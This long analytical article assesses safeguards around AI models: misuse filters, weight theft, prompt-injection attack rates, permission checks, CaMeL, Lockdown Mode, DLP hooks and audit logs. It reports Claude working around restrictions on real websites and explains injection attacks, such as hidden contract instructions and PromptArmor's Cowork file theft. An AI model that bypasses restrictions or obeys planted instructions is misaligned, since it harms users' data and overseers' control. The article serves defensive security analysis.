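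Vetting can establish that an applicant is a real hospital or security firm, but not what each employee will ask the model to do, and someone who steals an account also gets its permissions. So it makes sense to keep some filters even for trusted customers. Anthropic's cyber rules seem to do this. They separate prohibited uses from high-risk uses that could be legitimate, and describe only the blocks on high-risk uses as specific to general access.

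### When the weights leave the provider

Every control in this section so far runs on computers the provider manages or depends on the provider's consent. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up both kinds of control. It can publish a classifier with the weights, but whoever downloads the files decides whether to run it. The developer has no accounts to close or traffic to review. It also can't withdraw the model after a jailbreak, and a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

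Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so publishing Fable 5's weights would also publish Mythos 5. The only remaining safeguard would be the caution the network learned in training, which someone with the weights could weaken by training them further.

Anthropic's testing suggests that a model can stop refusing harmful requests without losing much ability. For some of its biology tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, which had no training to refuse such requests. It did not compare the two versions directly, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version still showed some tendency to hold back on a small fraction of the dangerous tasks, so removing refusals may not remove all caution, though what remains would be a minor obstacle to someone intent on misuse.

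Fable's filters also depend on the security of the servers that hold the model, because anyone who steals the weights can run them without the filters. Anthropic concedes that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for instance through such a theft. Distillation is a slower way to get a similar result, because it copies the model's abilities through its answers but doesn't copy Fable's classifiers. Anthropic says this is why it treats suspected distillation like a dangerous request, although the same filter also protects the company from competitors.

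Filtering the training data, as EleutherAI did, is one of the few safety measures that remain in place after someone downloads the weights. But it doesn't offer the main benefit of trusted access, because every user gets the same model.

Filters on a closed model also can only delay misuse of an ability until an open-weight model has it too. Once a downloadable model can do what Fable's filters block, attackers can use that model instead. The delay is most useful if defenders use it to find and fix flaws first.

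### Ordinary misuse and other harms

Fable's special classifiers cover only a few subjects, and safety on other subjects depends much more on training. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the production filters off. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them with no system prompt, and to 99.53% with the system prompt from Claude's consumer app. The prompt thus prevented about nine-tenths of the failures that remained after training, while raising refusals of harmless requests from zero to 0.34%.

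These percentages depend on strict grading. Many of the failed responses concerned illegal drugs, and in those the model often declined the request but then added practical details meant to make drug use safer. The results also don't show what the model would do without refusal training, so they can't fully separate the effects of training from those of the prompt. They do make it implausible that outside controls account for nine-tenths of protection against misuse in general, as they seem to for the Firefox exploits.

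Conversations that may harm the user follow the same pattern. Anthropic found that some of Fable 5's results on suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. It corrected most of the problem by changing its app's system prompt while it worked on better training for later models. In long simulated conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time without a system prompt and 100% of the time with the app's prompt. The prompt is a control outside the model, and it clearly helped, but it works by instructing the model, and developers who use the API have to write an equivalent one.

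The misuse classifiers offer almost no protection for private data. They check for dangerous subjects, such as virology or exploit code. A contract sent to the wrong lawyer usually contains no such material, and an email instructing an agent to forward the user's bank statements doesn't need any. A fallback might even make some attacks easier, because it moves the user to an older model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 occurred on the fallback model.

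## How much do outside controls protect an AI agent from hostile text?

Misuse filters do little against prompt injection, so Anthropic relies on two other outside controls, both of which auto mode uses. Prompt injection probes scan whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. A separate classifier checks each action the model proposes and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

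Anthropic publishes attack rates for the same model with its safeguards on and off, so its tests are the best public evidence of how much these controls add. The most quoted result is for Claude Opus 4.8 working in a web browser. Professional red-teamers planted attacks in 129 web environments that were not part of its training, and made ten attempts in each. The attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 repeats both figures and adds that updated safeguards lowered the rate to 0.08%.

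An older result is much less encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which Opus 4.6 operated a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Safeguards reduced the share of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once from 78.6% to 57.1%.

The safeguards cut attack success by about 98% in the browser test and 27% in the other, but the two figures use different measures. The browser figure is based on the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the other on the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. Measured by scenario, the browser reduction for Opus 4.8 was 94%, from 81 of the 129 environments to 5. Measured by first attempt, the reduction for Opus 4.6 in the other test was 46%, from 17.8% to 9.7%. By either measure, the safeguards were far more effective in the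 browser.

The result for Opus 4.6 also seems to rest on very few cases. Later system cards describe 14 graphical scenarios, and 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14. If the earlier test had the same number, the safeguards reduced the scenarios where an attack succeeded within 200 attempts by only three, from 11 to 8.

| Model and surface | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
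|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | All attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 62.8% | 3.9% | 94% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | All attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8, graphical interface | All attempts | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | First attempt | 17.8% | 9.7% | 46% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 27% |

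All these rates are for models with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

### Surface, attempts and attackers

The safeguards' effect varies widely by surface, even with the same model. In the three rows for Opus 4.8 that count all attempts, the safeguards removed 98% of successful attacks in the browser, 70% in coding and 28% on the graphical interface. The number of graphical interface scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight, probably by chance. A company that quotes a single figure for "prompt injection protection" has either averaged over differences this large or picked one surface.

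Those rows differ in attacker as well as surface. People wrote the browser attacks, while Shade, an automated tool made by Gray Swan, produced the coding and graphical attacks. So part of the gap may come from the attackers rather than the surface.

The number of attempts matters because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. About a fifth of the scenarios held after 200 attempts on Opus 4.6, whereas practically all would have broken if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. Repeated attempts eventually break the weak scenarios but keep failing on the strong ones. This also explains how a safeguard can nearly halve the success rate of first attempts and still help much less against someone who keeps trying.

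Outside a laboratory, an attacker can spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, where it reaches every agent that summarises the mail. If the browser rates applied, about 315 agents would be hijacked at 31.5% and about one at 0.08%. With a million inboxes, the 0.08% rate would mean 800 hijacked agents. Real attacks won't match the test rates exactly, but a low rate can still produce many victims when sending another email costs almost nothing.

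An adaptive attacker changes its attack in response to what the model does. Testing only against a fixed list of known attacks can make a system look safer than it is, because its developer may have trained it against similar ones. Shade, an adaptive attacker, combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human testers. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic used both the existing version of Shade and a stronger one that Gray Swan had trained for longer on more varied attacks. In coding, without probes, the existing version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 and the stronger version in 90.93%. With probes on, the stronger version succeeded in 18.21% of attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

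Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. The attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt. That caution is fair, but anyone can subscribe to the same product and practise on it privately, so an attacker may have made a thousand practice attempts before the first one on a victim.

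These coding results are a reason to temper the enthusiasm that greeted Opus 5 in July, when none of the browser attacks succeeded with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal because OpenAI had admitted the problem might never be fully solved. But the test included only 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 environments. Even if those were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%. In the September browser test, attacks also never succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on, but Anthropic's testers had developed them against the older Opus 4.7, so the attacks weren't tailored to auto mode.

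The quality of the safeguards matters too. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards therefore stopped 5% of the attacks that succeeded against the model alone, while the new ones stopped over 80%. A measurement taken before the upgrade would have suggested that outside controls hardly mattered.

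Evidence from Meta also suggests that outside controls help protect agents. The company publishes a separate set of guardrails in which one classifier screens for injected text and another AI system checks whether the agent is still doing its task. VentureBeat reports that the two together cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. That is a reduction of about 90%, though the benchmark uses known attacks.

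VentureBeat also points out that the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own browser products and not to the API, where the model comes without those safeguards. A developer who builds a browser agent on the API without adding safeguards should expect a rate closer to the 31.5%.

### The model has improved too

Training has also made models harder to hijack, and some of the gains are as large as those from outside controls. The clearest comparison comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with several AI developers and the British and American government bodies that test advanced models. The version in use in July 2026 had 28 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. Gray Swan and its partners selected its 1,130 attacks from public contests, keeping those that worked on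 several models.

Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Both models ran without added safeguards, so the improvement came from the model. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate after 15 attempts, at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%. Those companies may have had outside safeguards running during the test, which would make the gap between the models themselves wider.

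The change was larger in the browser test, where the success rate without safeguards fell 88% in about two months, from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5.

However, a model's low score on a benchmark can rise when the test changes. By September Gray Swan had enlarged its test to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the attack success rates against Opus 5 had risen to 0.4% after one attempt and 4.8% after 15. Opus 5 had not changed, but the new test also ran with Anthropic's misuse filters on, so an older model answered some of the requests. Claude Fable 5.1 did best on the enlarged test, with rates of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15.

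A new model can also be less robust than its predecessor. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, the model before it, but browser attacks succeeded against it five times as often (29.7% compared with 5.9%). Claude Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line, had the lowest browser attack success rate of any Claude model tested without safeguards in both July and September. Developers seem to have to train for resistance to injection separately from general ability, and that resistance can decline while they improve other things.

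### Dividing the credit

It would be convenient to say that outside controls provide, for example, 80% of an agent's protection and training the other 20%. But the credit depends on which one comes first, as it did with the refusal training and the filter earlier, so no such figure exists until someone chooses a rule for dividing it. An invented example shows how such a rule can work. Suppose a company could test the same agent with and without training against injection, and with and without outside controls, and got these success rates for attackers:

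| | No outside controls | With outside controls |
|---|---|---|
| No training against injection | 60% | 3% |
| With training | 30% | 0.5% |

Together, training and outside controls lower the rate by 59.5 percentage points, but each one's share depends on which the company counts first. If it counts training first, training lowers the rate from 60% to 30%, or 30 points. The outside controls then lower it to 0.5%, or 29.5 points, so the two look about equally important. If it counts the outside controls first, they lower the rate from 60% to 3%, or 57 points. That leaves 2.5 points for training, which makes it look almost useless.

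One solution is to average the results from the two orders. Training then accounts for (30 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 16.25 points and outside controls for (29.5 + 57) ÷ 2 = 43.25 points, or about 27% and 73% of the total. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the members of a group. It applies the same rule to every member, and the shares always add up to the total gain.

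But the average is a convention rather than a fact about the agent, and it can change if the company counts its probes and its action classifier as two layers instead of one. It also doesn't show what happens if a layer fails, which is what a security team is most likely to ask. In the example, the attackers' success rate rises from 0.5% to 30% without the outside controls, and to 3% without the benefit of training. Those two comparisons need no averaging and are more useful for deciding what to protect.

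Real data don't yet allow either calculation in full. Anthropic publishes the equivalent of the bottom row, a trained model with and without safeguards. The top row would require a version of the same model that had no training against injection, also tested with and without the safeguards. The "helpful-only" models that Anthropic uses in misuse tests wouldn't be a substitute, because learning to refuse a harmful request is different from learning to ignore an instruction in a web page.

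The closest substitute is to compare an older model with a newer one. In the July browser test, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 31.5% alone and 0.08% with auto mode. For Opus 5, it was 3.70% alone and zero with auto mode. Switching from Opus 4.8 alone to Opus 5 with auto mode therefore cuts the rate by 31.5 points, but the new model's share of that reduction depends on which change is counted first. If the new model is counted first, it accounts for 27.8 points, or 88%. If auto mode is counted first, the new model accounts for 0.08 points, or about 0.25%. Averaging the two results attributes 13.94 points to the new model and 17.56 to auto mode.

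With real figures, the order matters even more than in the invented example. In a browser, Opus 5 alone already stopped over 96% of injection attempts, so outside controls don't provide nearly all the protection there, although that was a reasonable claim for Opus 4.8. The comparison still can't show how much training contributes in total, because Opus 4.8 already had some training against injection and the two models differ in many other ways.

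### When layers fail together

Companies often describe their safeguards as layers, all of which an attack has to get through. Anthropic says that in auto mode, probes check what comes in, a classifier checks what goes out, and an attack must defeat both independently. The layers do act at different points, but it would take separate evidence to show that they also fail independently.

Measuring attack success with neither protection, with training alone, with outside controls alone, and with both would give some evidence of whether the two stop the same attacks. In the invented table, training alone halves the success rate and outside controls alone cut it to a twentieth. If the two worked independently, using both would leave a success rate of 1.5%. The table's figure is 0.5%, so in this example the controls are especially good at stopping attacks that still fool a trained model. A figure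 above 1.5% would mean that attacks that get past training also tend to get past the controls.

The second pattern may appear in the September coding test. Against the stronger version of Shade, the probes cut the attack success rate on Opus 5 by 80%, from 90.93% to 18.21%, but on Sonnet 5 by only 19%, from 19.47% to 15.76%. Sonnet 5 resisted most of the attacks on its own, and the probes missed most of the ones it didn't resist. With probes on, the two models had similar rates. A likely explanation is that Sonnet 5's training and the probes stop many of the same attacks, and that one group of attacks gets past both.

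Safeguards can also work well with one model and poorly with another. In the browser, one set of safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8, but only from 29.7% to 6.5% for Mythos 5. Anthropic responded with the updated safeguards, which reduced the rate for Mythos 5 to zero. A company that puts a new model behind its existing controls therefore needs to test the two together, even if the new model resists attacks better by itself.

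In Fable 5.1, an outside control against misuse weakened protection against hijacking. When the misuse filter flags a request about hacking, the product sends the request to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. In the coding test with the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases it answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, no attacks succeeded in the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

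The same thing happened to Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5. In June, Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.45% on the coding test, without the misuse filter and its fallback. In September, Fable 5 had a rate of 9.70%, with Opus 4.8 serving 99% of the valid responses. Changes in the test may explain some of the difference, but the fallback probably explains most of it.

The earlier claim by paddo that every successful attack on Fable 5.1 happened on the fallback model holds for coding but not for browser use. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through a fallback and the other 8 were against Fable 5.1 itself. Fallbacks occurred in only 16% of browser attempts, but about 12% of those attempts succeeded, compared with below 1% of the rest. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the fallback made no measurable difference. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect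 one another. For now, the filter that keeps criminals from using Fable 5.1's hacking skills also makes some legitimate programmers' agents easier to hijack.

### Controls that hold even if the model is fooled

Probes and action classifiers have to recognise an attack, and text that fools one AI system may fool another. A fixed control avoids this problem because it limits what the agent can do even when the text has fooled the model.

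The Next Web's opinion article *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* traces the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The study defined the "reference monitor", the component of a computer system that decides whether to allow an action. People should trust the monitor only if nobody can tamper with it, every access goes through it, and it is small enough to verify completely.

The article argues that a language model fails all three requirements. An attacker can tamper with the model, because text in a document can change how it behaves. The model doesn't reliably act as a gate, because it can't always tell an instruction from the data it is reading. And nobody can verify billions of weights the way an engineer can check a short program. The same argument applies to probes and AI classifiers. Auto mode may check every action, but its classifier is also a neural network that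 nobody can fully verify, so it isn't a reference monitor by the 1972 standard.

The alternative that the article describes is a permission check before a tool runs. Take the earlier request to summarise a contract and email it to a lawyer, and suppose that someone has hidden a line in the contract telling the agent to send a copy to a stranger. The check would work like this:

1. The model reads the contract and, fooled by the hidden line, proposes two emails.
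2. Each proposal goes to a small program outside the model, which treats it as a request and not as a command.
3. The program compares the request with the organisation's policy and with the permissions the agent has for this task. Here, the agent may send email only to the lawyer's address.
4. The program sends the first email, refuses the second and records both decisions in a log.

Although the model failed completely at step 1, the stranger still gets nothing. The program didn't need to detect the hidden line or include any code specific to prompt injection.

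The check blocks only what the permissions forbid, though. If the hidden line were an instruction to leave a penalty clause out of the summary, the check would let the email through, because both the recipient and the action would be legitimate. Somebody also has to specify in advance that this task needs only one address. That is easy for an accounts department that sends the same report every Friday. But a personal assistant that does something different every hour would need new permissions each time, and a user who grows tired of setting them will probably allow everything.

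A fixed rule can also have a gap that its designers overlooked. Within days of the launch of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the security company PromptArmor stole files from it in a test. According to VentureBeat, Cowork ran in a sandbox that restricted which internet addresses it could contact, but Anthropic's own API was on the approved list. PromptArmor hid instructions in a file that looked like a harmless add-on, and Claude sent the user's confidential files through that approved address. The attack worked on both Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, and the smaller Haiku. The sandbox enforced its rule correctly, but the rule didn't prevent data sent to Anthropic from reaching someone else.

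### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, goes further than a permission check by separating planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program, such as "find the contract, summarise it, send the summary to the lawyer". A second model, which has no tools, reads the contract and writes the summary. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

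An instruction hidden in the contract can reach only the second model. It may distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan, because the plan was complete before anyone opened the contract. The Next Web describes this security as provable and says that it holds even if the underlying model stays vulnerable. That claim is much stronger than a low attack rate because it doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried. But it covers only what the agent does with its tools, not whether the text it produces is true.

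CaMeL's protection makes an agent less useful. It suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request, but works much less well for "read my email and deal with whatever needs doing", because the right steps depend on emails the planning model isn't allowed to see. Developers also have to write the policies, and a strict policy will block some legitimate actions or send them to the user for approval. Those approvals have the same weakness as Claude Code's permission prompts, nearly all of which users approved.

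So the tasks that gain the most from an agent's judgment are often the hardest to protect in this way, because the ability to change its plan in response to what it reads makes an agent both useful and vulnerable.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a simpler fixed control called Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks most of the routes by which an injected instruction could send data to an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. Almost four months later, on 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own ChatGPT Business accounts.

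OpenAI calls Lockdown Mode "deterministic", meaning that it disables features by rule and doesn't ask an AI system to judge each case. For example, ChatGPT normally fetches live web pages, and an injected instruction could tell it to request an address that contains the user's private data, which the attacker would then read in their server's records. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT sees only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also stops displaying images from the web, because loading them means requesting an address too.

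Lockdown Mode also turns off agent mode and deep research, in which ChatGPT reads many sources to write a long report. ChatGPT can no longer download files for analysis, and code it writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, can't connect to the network. On personal accounts, the setting blocks live access to outside services and stops connected apps from changing or sending anything where that would conflict with its protections.

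Outside controls still leave much unprotected. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that, even with the setting on, an injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file can make an answer wrong. An apartment listing that instructs an AI to recommend it would work as well as before. The setting doesn't change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or whether OpenAI may train on the user's chats. It also doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so a programmer who turns it on in ChatGPT may be less protected than they think.

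For organisations with managed accounts, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically switch off apps. An administrator decides which apps and actions remain available, and OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose effects an attacker might be able to see. For example, a post to a public page could contain stolen data. A careless administrator can therefore allow the kind of data theft that Lockdown Mode was meant to prevent.

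The mode is a fixed control because text on a web page can't turn it off. Users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat, though, and an attacker might use the page to persuade them to do so by claiming that the page needs full access to work properly.

Lockdown Mode meets the first of the 1972 conditions fairly well, since an attacker's text can't rewrite the rule. It meets the second less well, because Codex and the apps an administrator enables give data other ways out. On the third, outsiders have to rely on what OpenAI says. OpenAI says the setting reduces the risk of stolen data but doesn't guarantee against it, and mentions unforeseen combinations of features as one remaining danger.

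In the contract example, Lockdown Mode on a personal account could stop a hidden instruction from sending the contract to a stranger, but it could also stop ChatGPT from emailing the summary to the lawyer. The user would have to upload the contract, copy the summary and send it by hand. OpenAI says that most users don't need the setting, and few people would want to give up that much convenience for everyday work. For an executive discussing a merger, the added protection may be worth the inconvenience.

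Anthropic made a similar trade-off in its own work. In October 2026, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. These were failures of the model's judgment and didn't require an attacker. One of Anthropic's responses was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A model without internet access can't reach a real website, whatever its reasoning, but its developer learns less about how it behaves on the live web.

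## What do data loss prevention, audit logs and identity controls do for a business?

Misuse filters look for dangerous subjects and injection probes look for planted instructions, so neither will stop an honest employee from pasting a client list into a chat. The model probably won't prevent this either, since it rarely has information about which data the employer lets staff share. Businesses handle this problem with three kinds of control that are older than chatbots: data loss prevention (DLP) software, audit logs, and identity controls, which tie each account and its permissions to a verified person, role or organisation.

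### Checking a prompt before the model reads it

Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes how businesses on the Claude Enterprise plan can connect their data loss prevention software to Claude. An employee's prompt goes to Anthropic as usual. Before running the model, Anthropic sends the conversation to a server operated by the business or its security supplier. It waits up to five seconds, or another limit set by the business, for the server to reply "allow" or "deny". If the reply is "allow", the model answers normally. If it is "deny", the request never reaches the model, the employee sees a message explaining why, and Anthropic records the denial in the organisation's log.

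The server receives the conversation as the employee sees it, including earlier messages, text extracted from attachments, and anything returned by tools such as a Gmail connector. The request also normally identifies the employee, often by email address, according to Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration*. The business decides how its server reaches a verdict. A short program can find a payment card number because it has a predictable length and a check digit. Recognising a description of an unannounced merger takes something closer to judgment, so a business may use another AI system for that.

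Suppose an employee of an insurance company pastes 300 customer records into Claude, card numbers included, and asks it to remove the duplicates. The company's server looks for card numbers. The result depends on the company's settings as well as on the server:

| What happens | Does the model receive the records? | What the employee sees |
|---|---|---|
| The server replies "deny" | No | A message with the reason |
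| The server misses the card numbers and replies "allow" | Yes | A normal answer |
| The server fails, and the company allows requests on failure | Yes, unchecked | A normal answer |
| The server fails, and the company blocks requests on failure | No | No answer |
| The server replies "deny" in shadow mode, a trial setting that blocks nothing | Yes | A normal answer |
| The company has excluded the employee's role from checks | Yes, unchecked | A normal answer |
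| The employee uploads a screenshot of the records instead | Yes, with the image unchecked | A normal answer |

The employee gets a normal answer in five of the seven cases, so an answer from Claude doesn't prove that the company has approved the request.

A denial keeps the model from seeing the records or doing anything with them, but Anthropic still has a copy, because the check happens on its servers after the prompt has left the employee's computer. In the Claude app, the blocked message also stays in the conversation, under the usual retention rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* wrongly reported at launch that blocked data "stays inside the enterprise perimeter".

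A denial can also block the rest of the conversation. Each new request includes the earlier messages, so a server that checks the whole conversation will deny the employee's next message, even if it only says "sorry, ignore that". The employee has to edit the original message or start a new chat.

### Settings that let data through

When a company first saves its settings, the default is to allow requests if the server fails, according to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*. This is practical because the stricter setting lets one broken server cut off every employee it covers. *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026), a review published by a security vendor, calls the choice of setting the most important security decision in the feature.

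If the server keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting it and applies the company's chosen failure setting to every request the server would have checked. After ten minutes, Anthropic starts testing whether the server has recovered. The log records the start of the outage but not the individual requests that went through unchecked. A company that allows requests on failure would have to search the conversations to find out whether any of those requests contained customer records.

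Failures may also be most common for the largest files. A conversation with long attachments can run to several megabytes, but nginx, a widely used web server, rejects anything over one megabyte by default, and Anthropic treats that rejection as a failure. With both defaults in place, the company's server would check a single pasted record but miss a file containing the whole customer database.

A company can start by checking only a percentage of requests. At 50%, the insurance records have an even chance of reaching the model unchecked. Each new message from the employee resends the whole conversation, so the server may still find the records later, but by then the model has already read them.

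Other limits don't depend on settings. The server can't delete the card numbers and let the rest through, though Claude could probably find the duplicates without them. The server also doesn't check the model's final answer, which it receives only if the employee sends another message. The feature doesn't cover software that a company builds on the API, or Claude on the Amazon and Google clouds. An insurer's customer service chatbot built this way would need separate controls, and it may handle more personal data in a day than the insurer's office staff do.

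### Checks on agents

Levi points out that the check runs each time the model does, which matters for agents. If Claude opens a web page, its text goes to the company's server before the model reads it, so the server can look for prompt injections as well as customer data. But if an agent needs 30 passes through the model and the server takes half a second on each, the checks add 15 seconds to the task.

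*Inference hooks* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement from August, described checks on what employees write and what tools return. Anthropic has since added a check on the actions the model proposes before they run, which is on by default in new configurations. In the earlier example of a contract with a hidden instruction, a server that flagged the stranger's address as unfamiliar could stop the theft. But the server gives one reply for all the actions in a response, so if Claude proposed the emails to the lawyer and the stranger together, it would have to stop both or neither. A permission check can judge each email separately.

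How much inference hooks reduce data loss depends on the server each business connects to them. Anthropic supplies only the checkpoint, so no single figure applies to every business.

### The equivalents from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Microsoft runs the check itself. Its customers write a policy that names types of sensitive information, and Microsoft 365 Copilot declines to answer prompts that contain them. For the insurance employee, the result would resemble a denial from an inference hook. The company wouldn't have to maintain a server, but it could run only the kinds of test that Microsoft supports.

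Google also has DLP rules for Gemini, which scan the Workspace data and other sources Gemini uses to answer a prompt. They can prevent it from using sensitive files in Google Drive, and support for Gmail and Google Chat is in beta. These rules are useful when the risk comes from a document that Gemini finds by itself, which the employee may not have known it would read.

OpenAI had no comparable check for ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2026, according to Levi. Businesses can connect DLP products to their ChatGPT data, as OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) explains. These products can find and delete sensitive material, but usually only after the model has read it.

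### What the logs record

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer compliance interfaces, which let a company's own software download records of what employees have done. Anthropic's includes an Activity Feed with entries for logins, new chats, uploaded files, changed settings and hundreds of other events. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, entries become available within a minute and are kept for six years. Recording begins only when the company turns the interface on, so a business that does this after an incident won't have entries for earlier events.

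The feed doesn't contain what anyone typed. If the insurance company had no DLP check, the feed would show when the employee started a chat, and an investigator with a more powerful access key could then read the chat and find the customer records. If the employee had deleted the chat, the investigator would learn only that it had existed and when it was deleted. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* therefore advises companies that must keep such material, for example for a lawsuit, to copy it to their own archive as it arrives.

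The interface also covers sessions in Claude's coding and office tools, but it returns no prompts or answers from software that uses an API key, and nothing from Claude Code when a company runs it through another firm's cloud. When an agent works on someone's laptop, the transcript contains the instructions and tool results that reached Anthropic, but not everything that happened on the machine. The transcript also leaves out the model's reasoning, so an investigator may learn that an agent deleted a file without learning why.

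OpenAI's records include conversations, uploaded files and memories (details ChatGPT stores about a user between chats). In December 2025 OpenAI added logs of administrators' actions, logins and the use of Codex. As of June 2026, OpenAI kept data on its compliance log platform for only 30 days, so customers that wanted a longer history had to download the data continuously. Microsoft falls between OpenAI and Anthropic, keeping records of changes to Copilot agents for 180 days, or up to a year on its more expensive E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*. A company that discovers a leak after two months could therefore have every relevant entry from Anthropic but none from OpenAI, unless it had saved its own copies.

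A company can use these records to find out how many customers a leak affected, which it may need to know before it can warn them. The records may also deter an employee who knows the employer can read the chats, but they cannot retrieve data that has already leaked.

### Accounts, roles and leavers

With single sign-on, employees log in to Claude or ChatGPT through their employer's identity system, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. That system checks who they are and passes the result to the AI product, so the employer can set the rules for passwords and extra login steps in one place. Both products also support SCIM, a standard for syncing accounts with the company's staff directory. A new employee gets an account automatically. When someone leaves and the company removes them from the directory, they lose the account, along with its chats and connections to company files. Without automatic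 syncing, an administrator has to remember to remove the account by hand.

Roles then determine what each person can do. On Claude Enterprise, only owners, not administrators, can configure inference hooks, so most employees can't turn off the checks on their own prompts. But roles can also leave gaps. One option limits the checks to selected custom roles, so Anthropic doesn't check the prompts of owners, whose accounts have the most power. A company might choose this option for a small trial and forget to change it.

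Agents complicate identity controls because they act for someone else. If an agent uses an employee's account, it has all of that employee's permissions, and the log may not show whether the employee or the agent opened a file. If the agent has its own identity, the company can give it fewer permissions and shut it off without locking out the employee. Anthropic uses a separate agent identity for scheduled Cowork tasks that run in the cloud. The record assigns each session to the agent and names the person who started it. Microsoft's log uses different types of entry for files a person opens directly and files Copilot reads for them.

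When software uses an API key, Anthropic's feed identifies the key rather than a person. If several developers share one key, their employer needs its own records to tell them apart.

### When the controls failed

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat ignored a data loss prevention rule for about four weeks in early 2026. From at least 21 January, it summarised confidential emails in users' Drafts and Sent folders, even where company policy excluded them, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. Microsoft first alerted customers on 3 February. It found the faulty code and began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem, but on 19 February the fix had still not reached some customers. According to GMX, the National Health Service in England appeared to be among those affected, though it told the BBC that no patient information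 had been exposed.

Microsoft said in its defence that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, since the emails were the user's own, and it suggests that the permissions kept working while the DLP rule failed. The damage may therefore have been small, but these customers had set the rule specifically to keep the emails away from Copilot, and it failed to do so for weeks. A safer model would not have helped, because the fault was in the ordinary software that selected which emails to give it.

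In an earlier failure, Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording in the audit log that it had read it. Zack Korman, the technology chief of the security training company Pistachio, noticed this in July 2025 and found that a user could make it happen with an ordinary request, as he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. A dishonest employee could have used the flaw to read documents without leaving a record. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it in August, but told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. Another security researcher had reported the problem a year before. Tony Redmond's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) confirmed that the missing file details now appeared, but the fix gave customers no way to tell which older records were incomplete.

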